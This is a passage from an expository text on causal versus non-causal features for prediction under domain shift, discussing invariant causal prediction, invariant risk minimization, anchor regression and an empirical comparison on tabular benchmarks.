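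The guarantee assumes that the target's noise has the same distribution in every domain, which is not true in the example with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. When the target is predicted from its true cause, X₁, alone, the error variance doubles between domains, so the test rejects that subset. When it is predicted from X₂ alone or from both features, the error variance is almost the same in the two domains. With 1,000 records from each domain, the quicker of the two tests that Peters and colleagues propose, which compares the means and variances of the errors, would usually keep these two subsets. The method would then return X₂, an effect of the target, as its cause.

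### Invariant risk minimization

Choosing among subsets of features makes little sense when the features are pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* describes a hypothetical network that has learned to tell cows from camels by their backgrounds, green pasture or sand, and misclassifies a cow on a beach. The cow occupies different pixels in different photographs, so the network can't rely on a fixed subset of them and has to build a suitable feature itself.

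Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation Φ of the input on which one and the same classifier w is the best possible in every training domain. Write R^e for the average loss in domain e. The objective is to

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin_v R^e(v∘Φ) for every training domain e.

A background feature should fail the constraint, because the best way to use it depends on how often cows stand on grass in each domain. Solving this directly is difficult, since every constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

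minimise Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the predictions by a common factor would reduce the loss in that domain. For the pooled predictor above, which uses X₁ and X₂, it is +0.59 when σ² = 10 and −0.59 when σ² = 20, so the predictions are slightly too large in the first domain and too small in the second. The derivative is zero in both domains for only two linear predictors, X₁ itself and the one that always predicts zero.

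Even in this favourable case, the result depends on λ. The pooled predictor's losses add up to 1.9 and X₁'s add up to 30, so X₁ has a lower IRMv1 objective than the pooled predictor only if λ is above about 41. The training data don't determine how large λ should be.

A zero penalty does not guarantee a stable relation either. In the example from Kamath and colleagues, shape agrees with the label in 90% of images, while colour agrees in 80% in one training domain and 75% in the other. With the labels coded as +1 and −1, suppose a predictor follows the sign of the shape and gives ±0.956 when shape and colour agree and ±0.294 when they disagree. It is overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second, and the two errors cancel exactly, so the penalty is zero in both domains. Its training losses are 0.151 and 0.167, lower than the 0.18 for shape alone, so it achieves a lower IRMv1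 objective than shape at every λ. If colour then agrees with the label in only 20% of images, its loss rises to 0.35, compared with 0.28 for a predictor trained in the ordinary way. The original constraint would exclude this predictor, because it requires the average label for a given prediction to be the same in both domains.

Having few domains makes this worse. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization*, each domain contributes one equation that a linear predictor must satisfy. Two domains and 25 features therefore leave a set of solutions with about 23 free dimensions, and most of these solutions are unrelated to causes. Nastl and Hardt cite *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) for further major failures, and list several later methods meant to fix them.

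### The wrong kind of invariance

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the distribution of the target given the features constant across environments. Behnam and Wang point out that this suits only some causal structures. When the features are effects of the target, a method should instead keep the distribution of the features given the target constant, and for a third structure, it should keep the distribution of the features alone constant.

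Enforcing the wrong stability condition can remove a good feature. Suppose an exposure raises the risk of a disease from 10% to 40%, and 20% of people in one region have had it, against 60% in another. The risk given exposure is the same in both regions, but 50% of ill people in the first region were exposed, against 86% in the second. A method that requires the distribution of features given the target to be the same in both regions would therefore discard the exposure, even though it is a stable cause.

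Behnam and Wang tested the idea on Colored MNIST, with 5,000 images from each training domain and five runs per method. Ordinary training averaged 27.2% accuracy in the test domain, and IRM, which they say enforces the wrong invariance here, averaged 21.3%. Their method, SaCRL, which chooses among the three invariances during training, averaged 45.2%.

This is weak evidence that the wrong invariance caused the worse result. The standard deviation between runs was 11 points for ordinary training and 13 for IRM, so a gap of 6 points could easily be chance. CIRCE, which enforces what Behnam and Wang consider the right invariance, did worst. It scored 10.3%, about what a model would get by following colour alone. Behnam and Wang suggest that CIRCE's penalty was too weak to overcome the colour shortcut in the training time allowed.

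Shape satisfies all three invariances in this dataset, since its relation to the label and its overall distribution are the same in every domain. None of the three would require a network to stop using it, so the problem is probably in training rather than the choice of invariance. SaCRL led, but Behnam and Wang chose the strength of the penalty by its accuracy in the test domain, and 45.2% is still worse than guessing. On three collections of photographs and drawings, IRM and ordinary training were within half a point of each other on average.

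### Does a cause work the same way everywhere?

The differing food-stamp rules and the class-size results from Tennessee and California are both evidence against the first premise. Nastl and Hardt regard such variation as normal and cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argues that causal regularities often hold within narrower limits than people assume.

A defender of the causal argument can reply that these accounts of the mechanism leave out causes. The mechanism for food stamps is the same everywhere once it includes the state's income limit, and the effect of class size may similarly depend on the supply of good teachers. This reply is fair when somebody can identify and record the missing variable, as with the income limit, but nobody has a complete list of such variables for class size. The reply also depends entirely on the data including every direct cause, which is rarely true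 of a survey with 25 questions.

### Missing causes

A missing cause does no harm if it is independent of the recorded features and equally common in every domain, because it then acts as ordinary noise. If its frequency changes between domains, the relationship between the recorded features and the target can change too. Suppose an exposure adds 30 percentage points to a baseline risk of 10%, and an unrecorded second cause adds another 20. If 10% of people in one domain and 50% in another have the second cause, the risk among exposed people is 42% in the first and 50% in the second.

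Indirect causes are unreliable for a related reason. Education probably affects diabetes through diet, weight and similar factors. If healthy food is cheap in one state and expensive in another, education may affect diabetes less in the first, even though the body responds to diet the same way in both. Peters and colleagues warn that replacing a direct cause with an indirect one can destroy the invariance.

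This is a problem for the strictest selection of causal features. Nastl and Hardt's strictly causal features for diabetes, such as education and marital status, are the most certain to be causes, but they probably act mostly through other variables, so they are not the direct causes the theorem is about. More direct causes, such as body mass index, are only arguably causal.

### Hidden confounders

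A confounder can undermine the argument that causal features are stable, even if it is equally common in every domain. For example, the hidden coin behind the black and white images made white look more effective than it was. When a feature is confounded like this, any domain that changes how the feature is produced can also change its relation to the target.

If the confounder shifts, the effect can be much larger. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, a hidden variable U affects both X and Y, and its average differs between domains. Y rises with X within each domain, but a line through the pooled data slopes down. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. IRM and two other methods designed to work in new domains learned similarly wrong relations.

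The appendix gives equations for simulations of this kind: X = 0.3U + noise and Y = X − 2U + noise. U averages −2 and 2 in the two training domains, and 0 and 4 in the test domains. Suppose U and both noise terms have a variance of 1 within each domain. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but the regression slope is 0.45 within a domain and −1.07 in the pooled training data.

Knowing the true effect of X on Y, meaning how Y would change if somebody changed X, is little help for predicting Y in a domain where U has moved. In the test domain where U averages 4, the true effect gives a squared error of 69, while a slope with the wrong sign gives 38. The wrong-signed slope does better there because a high X is a sign of a high U, which lowers Y, and the slope reflects this. Where U averages 0, the true effect does better, with an error of 5.0 compared with 7.2.

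Peters and colleagues extend their method to hidden confounders by requiring only that Y minus the effect of the causes have the same distribution in every domain. This works if the domains change X but not the confounder. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation, the extended method would reject the true effect, because Y − X averages 4 in one training domain and −4 in the other.

Reddy and colleagues propose giving the model information about U. In their simulation, adding summary statistics of X in each domain, such as its average, restored the correct upward slope, and adding a feature that U influences improved the predictions further. With the numbers above, we can infer the average of U in a domain from the average of X, so a linear model that also uses the average of X has an error of about 4.7 in both test domains. This method needs a batch of unlabeled records from the new domain. It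 also relies on the relation staying linear beyond the training range, which is not a safe assumption outside a simulation.

A feature can help in this way without causing the target. When causes are missing or hidden, a non-causal feature that stands in for them can make the predictions more stable, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the original argument.

### Domains that do not act on the features

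The last premise excludes changes that act directly on the target. A new blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes would violate it, since people with the same causes would receive different diagnoses. Peters and colleagues reply that one can often check whether such a change has occurred. Their reply is reasonable for a documented change in diagnostic rules, but less so for differences in how readily doctors test.

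The premise can also fail because of how researchers define the domains. Peters and colleagues show that splitting a dataset by a variable leaves the relation between the target and its direct causes unchanged if the target does not influence that variable, directly or indirectly. The sepsis data in *TableShift* are split by length of stay in intensive care, which sepsis can prolong. Suppose that a risk factor raises the chance of sepsis from 10% to 40%, and that 80% of patients with sepsis stay long, compared with 30% of those without it. Among patients with the risk factor, 64% of those who stay long and 16% of those who leave early have sepsis. A model trained on one group will therefore be badly wrong about the other, even though the risk factor affects sepsis in the same way in both.

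The theorem also assumes that the causal relation is known for every value the features might take. A model trained only on people with a body mass index below 35 has to extrapolate to estimate the risk at 45, even if the mechanism is the same. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the training domains together cover the full range of the causal factors. According to the paper, a model that succeeds in every domain must be optimal in each training domain and keep all the information about the causal factors. Success would be guaranteed by a representation that depends only on the causal factors, or by training data with every combination of causal and spurious factors. Neither guarantee can be verified with few training domains, and the paper argues that methods which push towards them can discard information the model needs. Nastl and Hardt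 found that, on real tabular data, such methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

### Effects can be just as stable

A symptom can be as reliable as a cause, as the example with the exposure showed, because the way a disease produces it is a mechanism too. If X₁ is the target's only cause and X₂ depends only on the target, then

P(y | x₁, x₂) is proportional to P(y | x₁) · P(x₂ | y).

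If domains differ only in how common each value of X₁ is, both factors stay the same, so the prediction from cause and effect together is as stable as the prediction from the cause alone.

In the example with domains A and B, suppose the noise in X₂ has a variance of 1 in both, so that only X₁ changes. Regression on both features then gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 and an error variance of 0.5 in each domain, half that of regression on X₁ alone. Invariant causal prediction accepts both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}, and returns their intersection, {X₁}. This is correct if the aim is to find causes, but it leaves out X₂, which would improve prediction in both domains.

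The effect in Jalaldoust and colleagues' example, which predicted the target better than the causes did in all three domains, is stable for the same reason. It copies the target 90% of the time in every domain, while the target depends on ten causes and on a hidden disturbance that can't be inferred from them. We can know in advance that such an effect is safe to use in a new domain only if we know that its mechanism is unchanged there, and the same is true of a cause.

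## How much accuracy stability costs

Leaving out an effect of the target protects a model against changes in that effect, but it also loses information. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work out the balance in an example based on skin cancer. It has two causes (X₁ and X₂) and two symptoms (X₃ and X₄). In the training domain,

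X₁ = U₁, X₂ = U₂
Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y
X₃ = Y + U₃, X₄ = Y + U₄.

The five noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The new domain adds t directly to each of X₁, X₂ and X₃. Shifts in the causes also shift their effects, so in total Y rises by 2t, X₃ by 3t and X₄ by 2t. The way X₄ depends on Y does not change.

Once the two causes are known, the only unknown part of Y is U_Y. A model that uses only the causes estimates it as 0 and predicts X₁ + X₂. Its expected squared error is the variance of U_Y, which is 1 for every t.

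Adding X₄ gives some information about U_Y, because X₄ − X₁ − X₂ = U_Y + U₄. Half the variance of this sum comes from U_Y, so the best estimate of U_Y is half the sum, and the prediction becomes (X₁ + X₂ + X₄)/2. The error is (U_Y − U₄)/2. Its variance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, which doesn't depend on t either.

With all four features, the best prediction is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3. In training, the error is (U_Y − U₃ − U₄)/3, with a variance of 3/9 = 1/3. In the new domain, the extra t in X₃ raises every prediction by t/3, so the expected squared error is 1/3 + t²/9.

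Of these three models, the one with all four features is best when t is below √1.5, or about 1.22. Above that, the model with the causes plus X₄ is best. The model with only the causes is never better than the one with the causes plus X₄, and it is better than the full model only when t is above √6, or about 2.45, which is almost two and a half times the standard deviation of the noise in X₃.

If the noise were normally distributed, these errors would mean that the causes carry 0.79 bits of information about the target in the training domain, the causes plus X₄ carry 1.29 bits, and all four features carry 1.58 bits. Keeping only the causes would therefore lose half the information.

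### Where the shift occurs

If only the causes shift, the full model's error stays at 1/3, and using only the causes triples it to 1. If both symptoms shift by t in the same direction, the full model's error is 1/3 + 4t²/9, so the causes-only model has the lower error once t exceeds about 1.22. If the symptoms shift by t in opposite directions, the shifts cancel and the full model's error stays at 1/3.

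A model restricted to an incomplete set of causes can be less accurate than one that uses every feature. Suppose the training data come from two domains that differ only in X₁. Every feature set that contains X₁ then passes the invariance test, so invariant causal prediction returns X₁ alone. X₁ is a cause, but the model also needs X₂, which shifts in the new domain. The error with X₁ alone is 2 + t², which is higher than the full model's for every t.

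Sometimes the feature set with the lowest error contains no causes. In the original example, a model that uses only the two symptoms has an error of 3/7 + t²/49, which is the lowest of any feature set for t between 1.21 and 1.87. The model underestimates the rise in Y, but the extra t in X₃ raises its predictions, so the two mistakes nearly cancel. If X₃ shifted down by t instead, the two mistakes would add up, and the error would be 3/7 + 25t²/49.

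Knowing the causal graph isn't enough to determine which set of features is best. Kostin and colleagues construct a case in which every feature but one is a cause of the target, and only the remaining feature's mechanism can change. Even in this case, more than half of all possible feature sets are the best choice for some change in that mechanism.

### Reducing the weight on an unstable feature

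A model can also keep an unstable feature but rely on it less. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, do this with the help of an anchor A, a variable that none of the others influence, such as the hospital or the batch of an experiment. They split each prediction error into the part that a linear regression on A can predict, written P_A(Y − Xb), and the rest. If A is the name of the domain, the first part is the average error in that domain. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients b that

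minimise E[(Y − Xb − P_A(Y − Xb))²] + γ · E[(P_A(Y − Xb))²].

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least squares. With γ = 0, differences in average error between domains don't count. As γ grows, the method increasingly favours coefficients whose average error is the same in every domain.

For linear systems, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst expected squared error over shifts that go in the directions in which A moves the variables in training and are up to √γ times as large as in training. Minimizing it with γ = 5 therefore gives the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to 2.24 times the training size. Least squares already protects against shifts as large as those in training.

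In the four-feature example, suppose X₃ is 1 higher in half the training domains and 1 lower in the other half, and nothing else differs between them. The weight on X₃ is then 1/(3 + 2γ). The table gives the squared error in the new domain for several values of t.

| Predictor | Weight on X₃ | t = 0 | t = 1.22 | t = 2.45 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.11 |
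| γ = 1 (least squares) | 1/5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.36 |
| γ = 5 | 1/13 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| γ → ∞ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causes only | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row is the full model from before, and the fourth is the model with the causes and X₄. Setting γ = 5 adds 0.1 to the squared error when nothing shifts, and the resulting predictor is more accurate than the model with only the causes until t reaches 9.8.

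These results depend on X₃ shifting across the training domains. If the domains differ only in X₁, the full model has the same average error in all of them, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression returns the full model for every γ. Kostin and colleagues note that invariant risk minimization also returns the full model in this case.

In an example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, a hidden confounder affects the feature and the target, and the anchor moves only the feature. The true causal slope is 1 and the least-squares slope is 1.67. When the feature shifts by 1.8 times the training amount, the squared error is 5 for the causal slope, 4.66 for least squares and 4.28 for anchor regression with γ = 5. The causal slope has a lower error than this anchor regression only when the shift is more than 3.46 times the training amount. In a second example, the confounder itself shifts, and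 the causal slope does worse than least squares and anchor regression at every shift size. Anchor regression can handle this kind of shift because it allows the anchor to act on the confounder or the target directly, whereas the minimax argument for causal features excludes such effects.

The fourth row of the table uses the stable blanket, here X₁, X₂ and X₄. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* proves that the stable blanket has the lowest average squared error of all feature sets for which the expected target, given the features, is the same in every environment. The stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket if nothing shifts, and only the parents if every feature shifts. Least squares approaches the same solution without any penalty as the training shifts grow. In the example, its weight on X₃ is 1/(3 + 2V), where V is the variance of the shift across training domains.

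When the graph is unknown, the paper's method fits a regression on every subset of features, discards the regressions that differ between environments or predict poorly, and averages the rest. Applied to protein measurements from the livers of mice on low-fat and high-fat diets, the method separated genes with a stable relation to a known cholesterol gene from those whose relation to it changed with diet. Like anchor regression, it can detect only the instabilities that occur between the training environments.

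### Relearning an unstable feature without labels

At the second hospital, use of the portable scanner was very informative about the diagnosis once one knew that the relationship between them had reversed. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) show how to learn about such a reversal without any diagnoses from the new hospital, by using a stable feature in their place.

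In the hospital example, dust work (C) matches the disease for 75% of patients at both hospitals. Suppose the scanner (S) matches it for an unknown share a. If C and S are independent given the disease, they agree with each other when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of patients for whom they agree is

0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.25 + 0.5a.

At the second hospital, C and S agree for 30% of patients, which anyone can count without knowing who is ill. Solving for a gives 10%, the correct figure. The remaining step is to combine the two features:

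logit P(Y | C, S) = logit P(Y | C) + logit P(Y | S) − logit P(Y),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). The adapted model is right for 90% of patients and has a log-loss gain of 0.601 bits, all the information in the two features. The gain was 0.189 bits with C alone and −0.993 bits with the old two-feature model.

The stable feature can be weak as long as it carries some information about the target, but a weaker feature requires more data. Here, the error in the estimate of a is twice the sampling error in the agreement rate. With 1,000 unlabelled patients, the 95% interval for a is about ±6 points.

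The method can fail badly if C and S are not independent given the disease. Suppose the second hospital uses the portable scanner for 70% of dust workers and 30% of everyone else, whether or not they are ill. C and S then agree for 70% of patients, and the formula gives a = 90%. The true figure is 60%, and the scanner adds no information about the disease beyond what dust work provides. Unlabelled data on these two features cannot reveal the mistake, because C and S would agree just as often if they were independent given the disease and S were right 90% of the time.

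On Colored MNIST, where shape and colour are independent given the label, adaptation raised test-domain accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%. A model trained on labelled test-domain images reached 89.9%. Invariant risk minimization reached 69.7%, but only 21.3% in Behnam and Wang's experiment on the same task, so its accuracy evidently depends a great deal on the details of training.

Adaptation also worked on artificial data designed to violate the independence condition, raising accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that a weaker condition may be enough. A simpler possible explanation is that the network, which receives both input columns, learned to use whether they are equal instead of using the unstable column directly. That feature satisfies the independence condition exactly.

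The gains on real images were smaller. On PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, adaptation added 2 to 3 points in each of the four test domains. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally well after proper tuning.

### Choosing with a few labelled cases

Labelled cases from the new domain allow a direct comparison of feature sets. Kostin and colleagues prove that when two models' expected squared errors in that domain differ by a margin Δ, on the order of 1/Δ labelled cases are enough to do as well as the better model. They also prove that no method can do so reliably with fewer than some constant times 1/Δ.

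The guarantee holds only if the training data are plentiful, the number of labelled cases grows at least slightly faster than the number of features, and the better model is close to the best linear model for the new domain, relative to the margin. With more than two candidates, the number of cases needed also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates that survive an initial screening.

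In the four-feature example, the margin between the full model and the stable blanket is |t²/9 − 1/6|. The next table leaves out the unknown constants, so only comparisons between its rows are meaningful.

| Shift t | Better model | Margin Δ | 1/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All features | 0.056 | 18 |
| 1.2 | All features | 0.007 | 150 |
| 3 | Stable blanket | 0.83 | 1.2 |

The choice between models is easy when the shift is large. Near the crossing point, telling them apart takes many labelled cases, but choosing the wrong one raises the error by only 0.007. The obvious method, picking the model with the lowest error on the labelled cases, has a weaker general guarantee that requires on the order of 1/Δ² cases, or 324 at t = 1.

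The procedure that achieves the faster rate splits the labelled cases in half. It fits a new model to the first half and discards every candidate whose predictions are too far from the new model's. If no candidate is left, it returns the new model, so the result should never be much worse than ignoring the training domain. Using the second half, it combines the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discards those too far from the average, and repeats until nothing changes.

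Kostin and colleagues simulated the four-feature example with four and eight labelled cases. For small shifts, the procedure did about as well as the full model, and for large shifts, about as well as the stable blanket. For medium shifts, four cases were too few to eliminate the unstable models, and the error rose above that of the stable blanket. It rose more when the list of candidates was longer, so causal knowledge helped by shortening the list. With eight cases, the problem was much smaller.

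They also experimented with real measurements from a Causal Chamber, a laboratory device with a known causal structure. The device is a tunnel with a light source, polarisers and sensors, and the task was to predict one sensor's reading from the other variables. The candidates were the feature sets that passed the invariance test across three training domains of 10,000 records each. In a new domain with a strong shift, the model trained on all the features had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error even with few labelled cases.

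In a second Causal Chamber experiment, the task was to estimate the brightness of the light source from photographs. The 21 candidates were linear models on top of a fixed image network. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled images sometimes did worse than training on those images alone. The new procedure avoided this problem, but the experiment had only five runs.

The gene-expression experiment used the ten most active genes in a dataset of human cells, one as the target and nine as features. The training data came from untreated cells and from cells in which researchers had suppressed one of three genes. The invariance test rejected every feature set, probably because many unrecorded genes act as confounders, so all 512 subsets became candidates. The experiment therefore tests how well one can select a model using labelled cells, and does not measure the value of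 causal knowledge. In all these experiments, Kostin and colleagues set the procedure's cut-offs by a rule of thumb that may not meet the theorem's requirements.

### When people respond to the model

The shifts discussed so far do not depend on which features the model uses. But people who know how a model works may change their features to get a more favourable prediction. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* gives the example of a car insurer whose model uses the number of safety features and the colour of the car. Installing safety features lowers both a customer's premium and the risk of a claim, but choosing a different colour lowers only the premium and so changes the relation between colour and claims.

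The paper treats this as a game in which the insurer picks a model and the customer then changes some of the features, but cannot change the target directly. A model that uses only the target's causes is unaffected by changes like the one in colour. A model that uses the stable blanket, which here excludes the effects that customers can manipulate, is at least as accurate as the causes-only model against two kinds of opponent. One wants to make the insurer's error as large as possible. The other wants a low (or high) prediction and weighs this against the cost of changing the features.

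Against the second opponent, the stable blanket predicts better than the causes because it uses more information and customers behave the same way under both models. The stable blanket and the causes both have a fixed relation to the target, so with either model the average prediction equals the average outcome, whatever the customers do. Customers can therefore lower their average prediction only by lowering their average risk, which gives them the same incentives under both models.

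The stable blanket is not always the best choice. In one of the paper's examples, the target is a fair coin and customers can manipulate one of its effects, X₂. Another effect, X₁, always matches the target when X₂ is 0 but sometimes differs from it when X₂ is 1. The stable blanket excludes X₂ and also X₁, which is downstream of it, so a model restricted to the stable blanket has no features and a squared error of 0.25. If X₁ is wrong 10% of the time when X₂ is 1, a model that uses both features has a squared error of at most 0.09, however customers manipulate X₂.

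The paper also describes a game on a Causal Chamber, in which an automated opponent chose among up to 49 settings of the device to push the average prediction down. The opponent strongly influenced only the model that used all the features. According to the graph based on the device's documentation, the stable blanket contains only the colour settings of the light source. A method that selected features using data from three training domains also included two sensors and had a lower error, probably because the documented graph leaves out a confounder such as background light.

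Reducing the weight on a feature also reduces people's incentive to manipulate it. Suppose that people in the four-feature example can raise X₃ by t, and that they choose t to maximize their prediction minus a penalty of t²/20. If the weight on X₃ is w, they choose t = 10w. With the full model's weight of 1/3, they raise X₃ by 3.3, and the squared error is 1.57. Dropping X₃ reduces the error to 0.50, but giving it a weight of 1/10 and adjusting the other weights to suit reduces the error further, to 0.43.

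Credit scores in the United States have traditionally counted card accounts that an applicant may use but isn't liable for. Some companies charged applicants a fee to add them to a stranger's well-kept account, which raised the applicant's score without changing how they repaid debts. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* cites an estimate that adding one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers into a higher credit category. In 2007 the score developer FICO announced that its next model would exclude these accounts. But lending rules require lenders to consider accounts that spouses share, and credit records don't show which users are spouses, so FICO reduced the weight of the accounts instead. Excluding them would have left overall accuracy about the same but made the score significantly less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

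## What happened when models were restricted to causal features

Nastl and Hardt tested the case for causal features on real data by training the same kinds of model on each of their feature groups and comparing the models' accuracy in a new domain. Fourteen of their 16 yes-or-no tasks come from *TableShift*, and the other two, on health care use and poverty, come from earlier work by Hardt and Kim. In the table, the arguably causal features include the causal ones.

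| Task | Training domain | New domain | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps | Other US regions | East South Central | 28 | 25 | 12 | 0 |
| Income | Other US regions | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Public health coverage | No disability | Disability | 19 | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Unemployment | High school diploma or more | No diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
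| Voting | Rest of the US | South | 54 | 36 | 8 | 0 |
| Diabetes | White | Other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | Normal weight or less | Overweight | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Low college completion | Some types of college | Other types | 118 | 34 | 11 | 0 |
| Maths tutor | About 700 schools | 10 schools | 15 | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 0 |
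| Death in hospital | Other insurance | Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 0 |
| Hospital readmission | Other admissions | Emergency room | 46 | 42 | 5 | 0 |
| Lead in children's blood | Higher family income | Lower family income | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | Longer | 40 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Health care use | Public insurance | Private insurance | 218 | 129 | 20 | 0 |
| Poverty | US citizens | Non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |

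Eleven of the tasks have no anti-causal features (effects of the target). In those tasks, dropping non-causal features can only remove features without a clear causal link, so it can't protect a model from an unstable effect of the target.

For each feature group, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model, including XGBoost and other tree ensembles, neural networks for tabular data, and causal methods such as invariant risk minimization (IRM). Eleven of these kinds need at least two training domains with enough data. Only eight tasks have that, so the other eight tasks used the remaining 12 kinds. The researchers ran 50 trials of each kind with different settings and kept the setting that was most accurate on held-out records from the training domain. They did not use records from the new domain for training or tuning. They trained 42,000 models for the main comparison and another 468,860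 for robustness checks and side experiments.

From the best models of each kind, they kept those that no other model beat in both domains. They also added the best *TableShift* result for each of its tasks. Those models used all the features, so the all-features group had the slight advantage of one extra candidate.

### All features did at least as well in every task

In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both domains, up to error bars. Neither causal selection was ever significantly better, though using all the features was not necessarily significantly better each time. Some of the error bars are wide. For example, the voting data cover only 8,280 people, and the in-domain test set is at most a tenth of them, so an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of more than 2 points. The arguably causal features also did at least as well as the strictly causal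 ones in all 16 tasks, up to error bars.

How much accuracy a model can lose when restricted to causal features varies a lot between tasks. In the diabetes task, even XGBoost with all the features beats always answering "no" by only about half a percentage point. In the income task, Reddy and colleagues report that a neural network with all the features scores 82.9% in the training domain and 81.5% in New England, while always giving the more common answer scores 67.9% and 60.2%.

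In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common answer for everyone. Models with only causal features also tended to have larger shift gaps than models with all the features, and the difference was significant in 7 tasks. The causal features had the smaller gap only for deaths in hospital, where the models predicted that everyone would survive. The accuracy of that prediction falls by 3.85 points in the new domain only because more patients die there. The gaps for all features and for arguably causal features were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

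Because a change in the base rate alone can produce a gap, Nastl and Hardt also compared balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on people with the target outcome and its accuracy on people without it. A rule that gives everyone the same answer scores 50% on this measure in every domain. Their findings also held on this measure.

### Anti-causal features helped

In the five tasks with anti-causal features, models that used only those features were no more accurate in the training domain than always giving the more common answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks, a result that Nastl and Hardt call astounding.

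This is less surprising because a feature can be informative without changing the best guess. Suppose 20% of people have a disease. One of its causes is present in 60% of ill people and 30% of healthy people, and one of its symptoms in 70% of ill people and 20% of healthy people. The risk is 33% for people with the cause and 47% for people with the symptom. With either feature alone, the best guess is therefore "no" for everyone, which is right 80% of the time. If the two features are independent given the disease, people with both have a risk of 64%. Answering "yes" for this group raises accuracy to 83.6%.

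This explains why the features can help together, but not why they still helped after the domain changed. Their relation to the target must have stayed at least partly intact. The gain in all five tasks is therefore evidence that effects of the target are not generally unsafe to use, although the tasks contain only 20 such features in total.

### Most of the gain comes before the clearly non-causal features

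Reddy and colleagues trained their own models on eight of these tasks, using the same feature groups. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight tasks, in percent. Group DRO trains for the group with the highest loss, and V-REx penalises differences in loss between training domains.

| Method | Causal, in domain | Arguably causal, in domain | All, in domain | Causal, new domain | Arguably causal, new domain | All, new domain |
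|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.9 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 54.4 | 62.3 | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

For XGBoost, adding the arguably causal features to the causal ones gains 6.8 points in the new domain, and adding the remaining features gains another 0.3. About 96% of the total gain therefore comes before the clearly non-causal features enter. This is partly because the second step adds fewer features, with 37 columns across the eight tasks compared with 105 in the first.

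Leaving out the clearly non-causal features lowers XGBoost's performance very little, but it doesn't reduce the shift gap much. The gap is −8.1 points with the arguably causal features and −8.2 with all features, compared with −11.3 with the causal features. These results don't show that causes are enough for good predictions, because many of the arguably causal features, such as body weight in the diabetes survey, may also be effects.

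For three of the five methods, the arguably causal features did slightly better than all the features in the new domain. With the plain neural network, they were 1.7 points worse in the training domain and 0.5 points better in the new one. Causal theory predicts this trade-off between accuracy and stability, but here it was very small. Reddy and colleagues averaged these results over five random, untuned settings per method, so poor settings may explain such small differences. XGBoost, the most accurate method, did not show the trade-off.

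Nastl and Hardt also removed the anti-causal and other non-causal features one at a time to see which ones helped. For income, accuracy in the new domain fell significantly when they removed marital status, the survey year or employer health insurance. State of residence helped predict hypertension, and opinions on subjects such as abortion and gun control helped predict voting. They suggest that most of these features reflect people's economic and social circumstances.

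This fits Reddy and colleagues' proposed explanation that non-causal features help because they stand in for hidden confounders. They asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list possible confounders, and its list for the food-stamp task included local economic conditions, though this doesn't show that those conditions are confounders. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who built WhyShift, a benchmark of tabular tasks, and who recommend collecting extra features that make the relation to the target more stable across domains, whether or not those features are causes.

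### The exception in the maths-tutor task

Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of the features for each of 14 tasks, leaving out the two intensive-care tasks with 7,491 features. They trained four of the strongest methods on every subset. No subset was significantly more accurate than the full set, except in the maths-tutor task. All the subsets that did better there left out the skill a problem tests, such as rounding.

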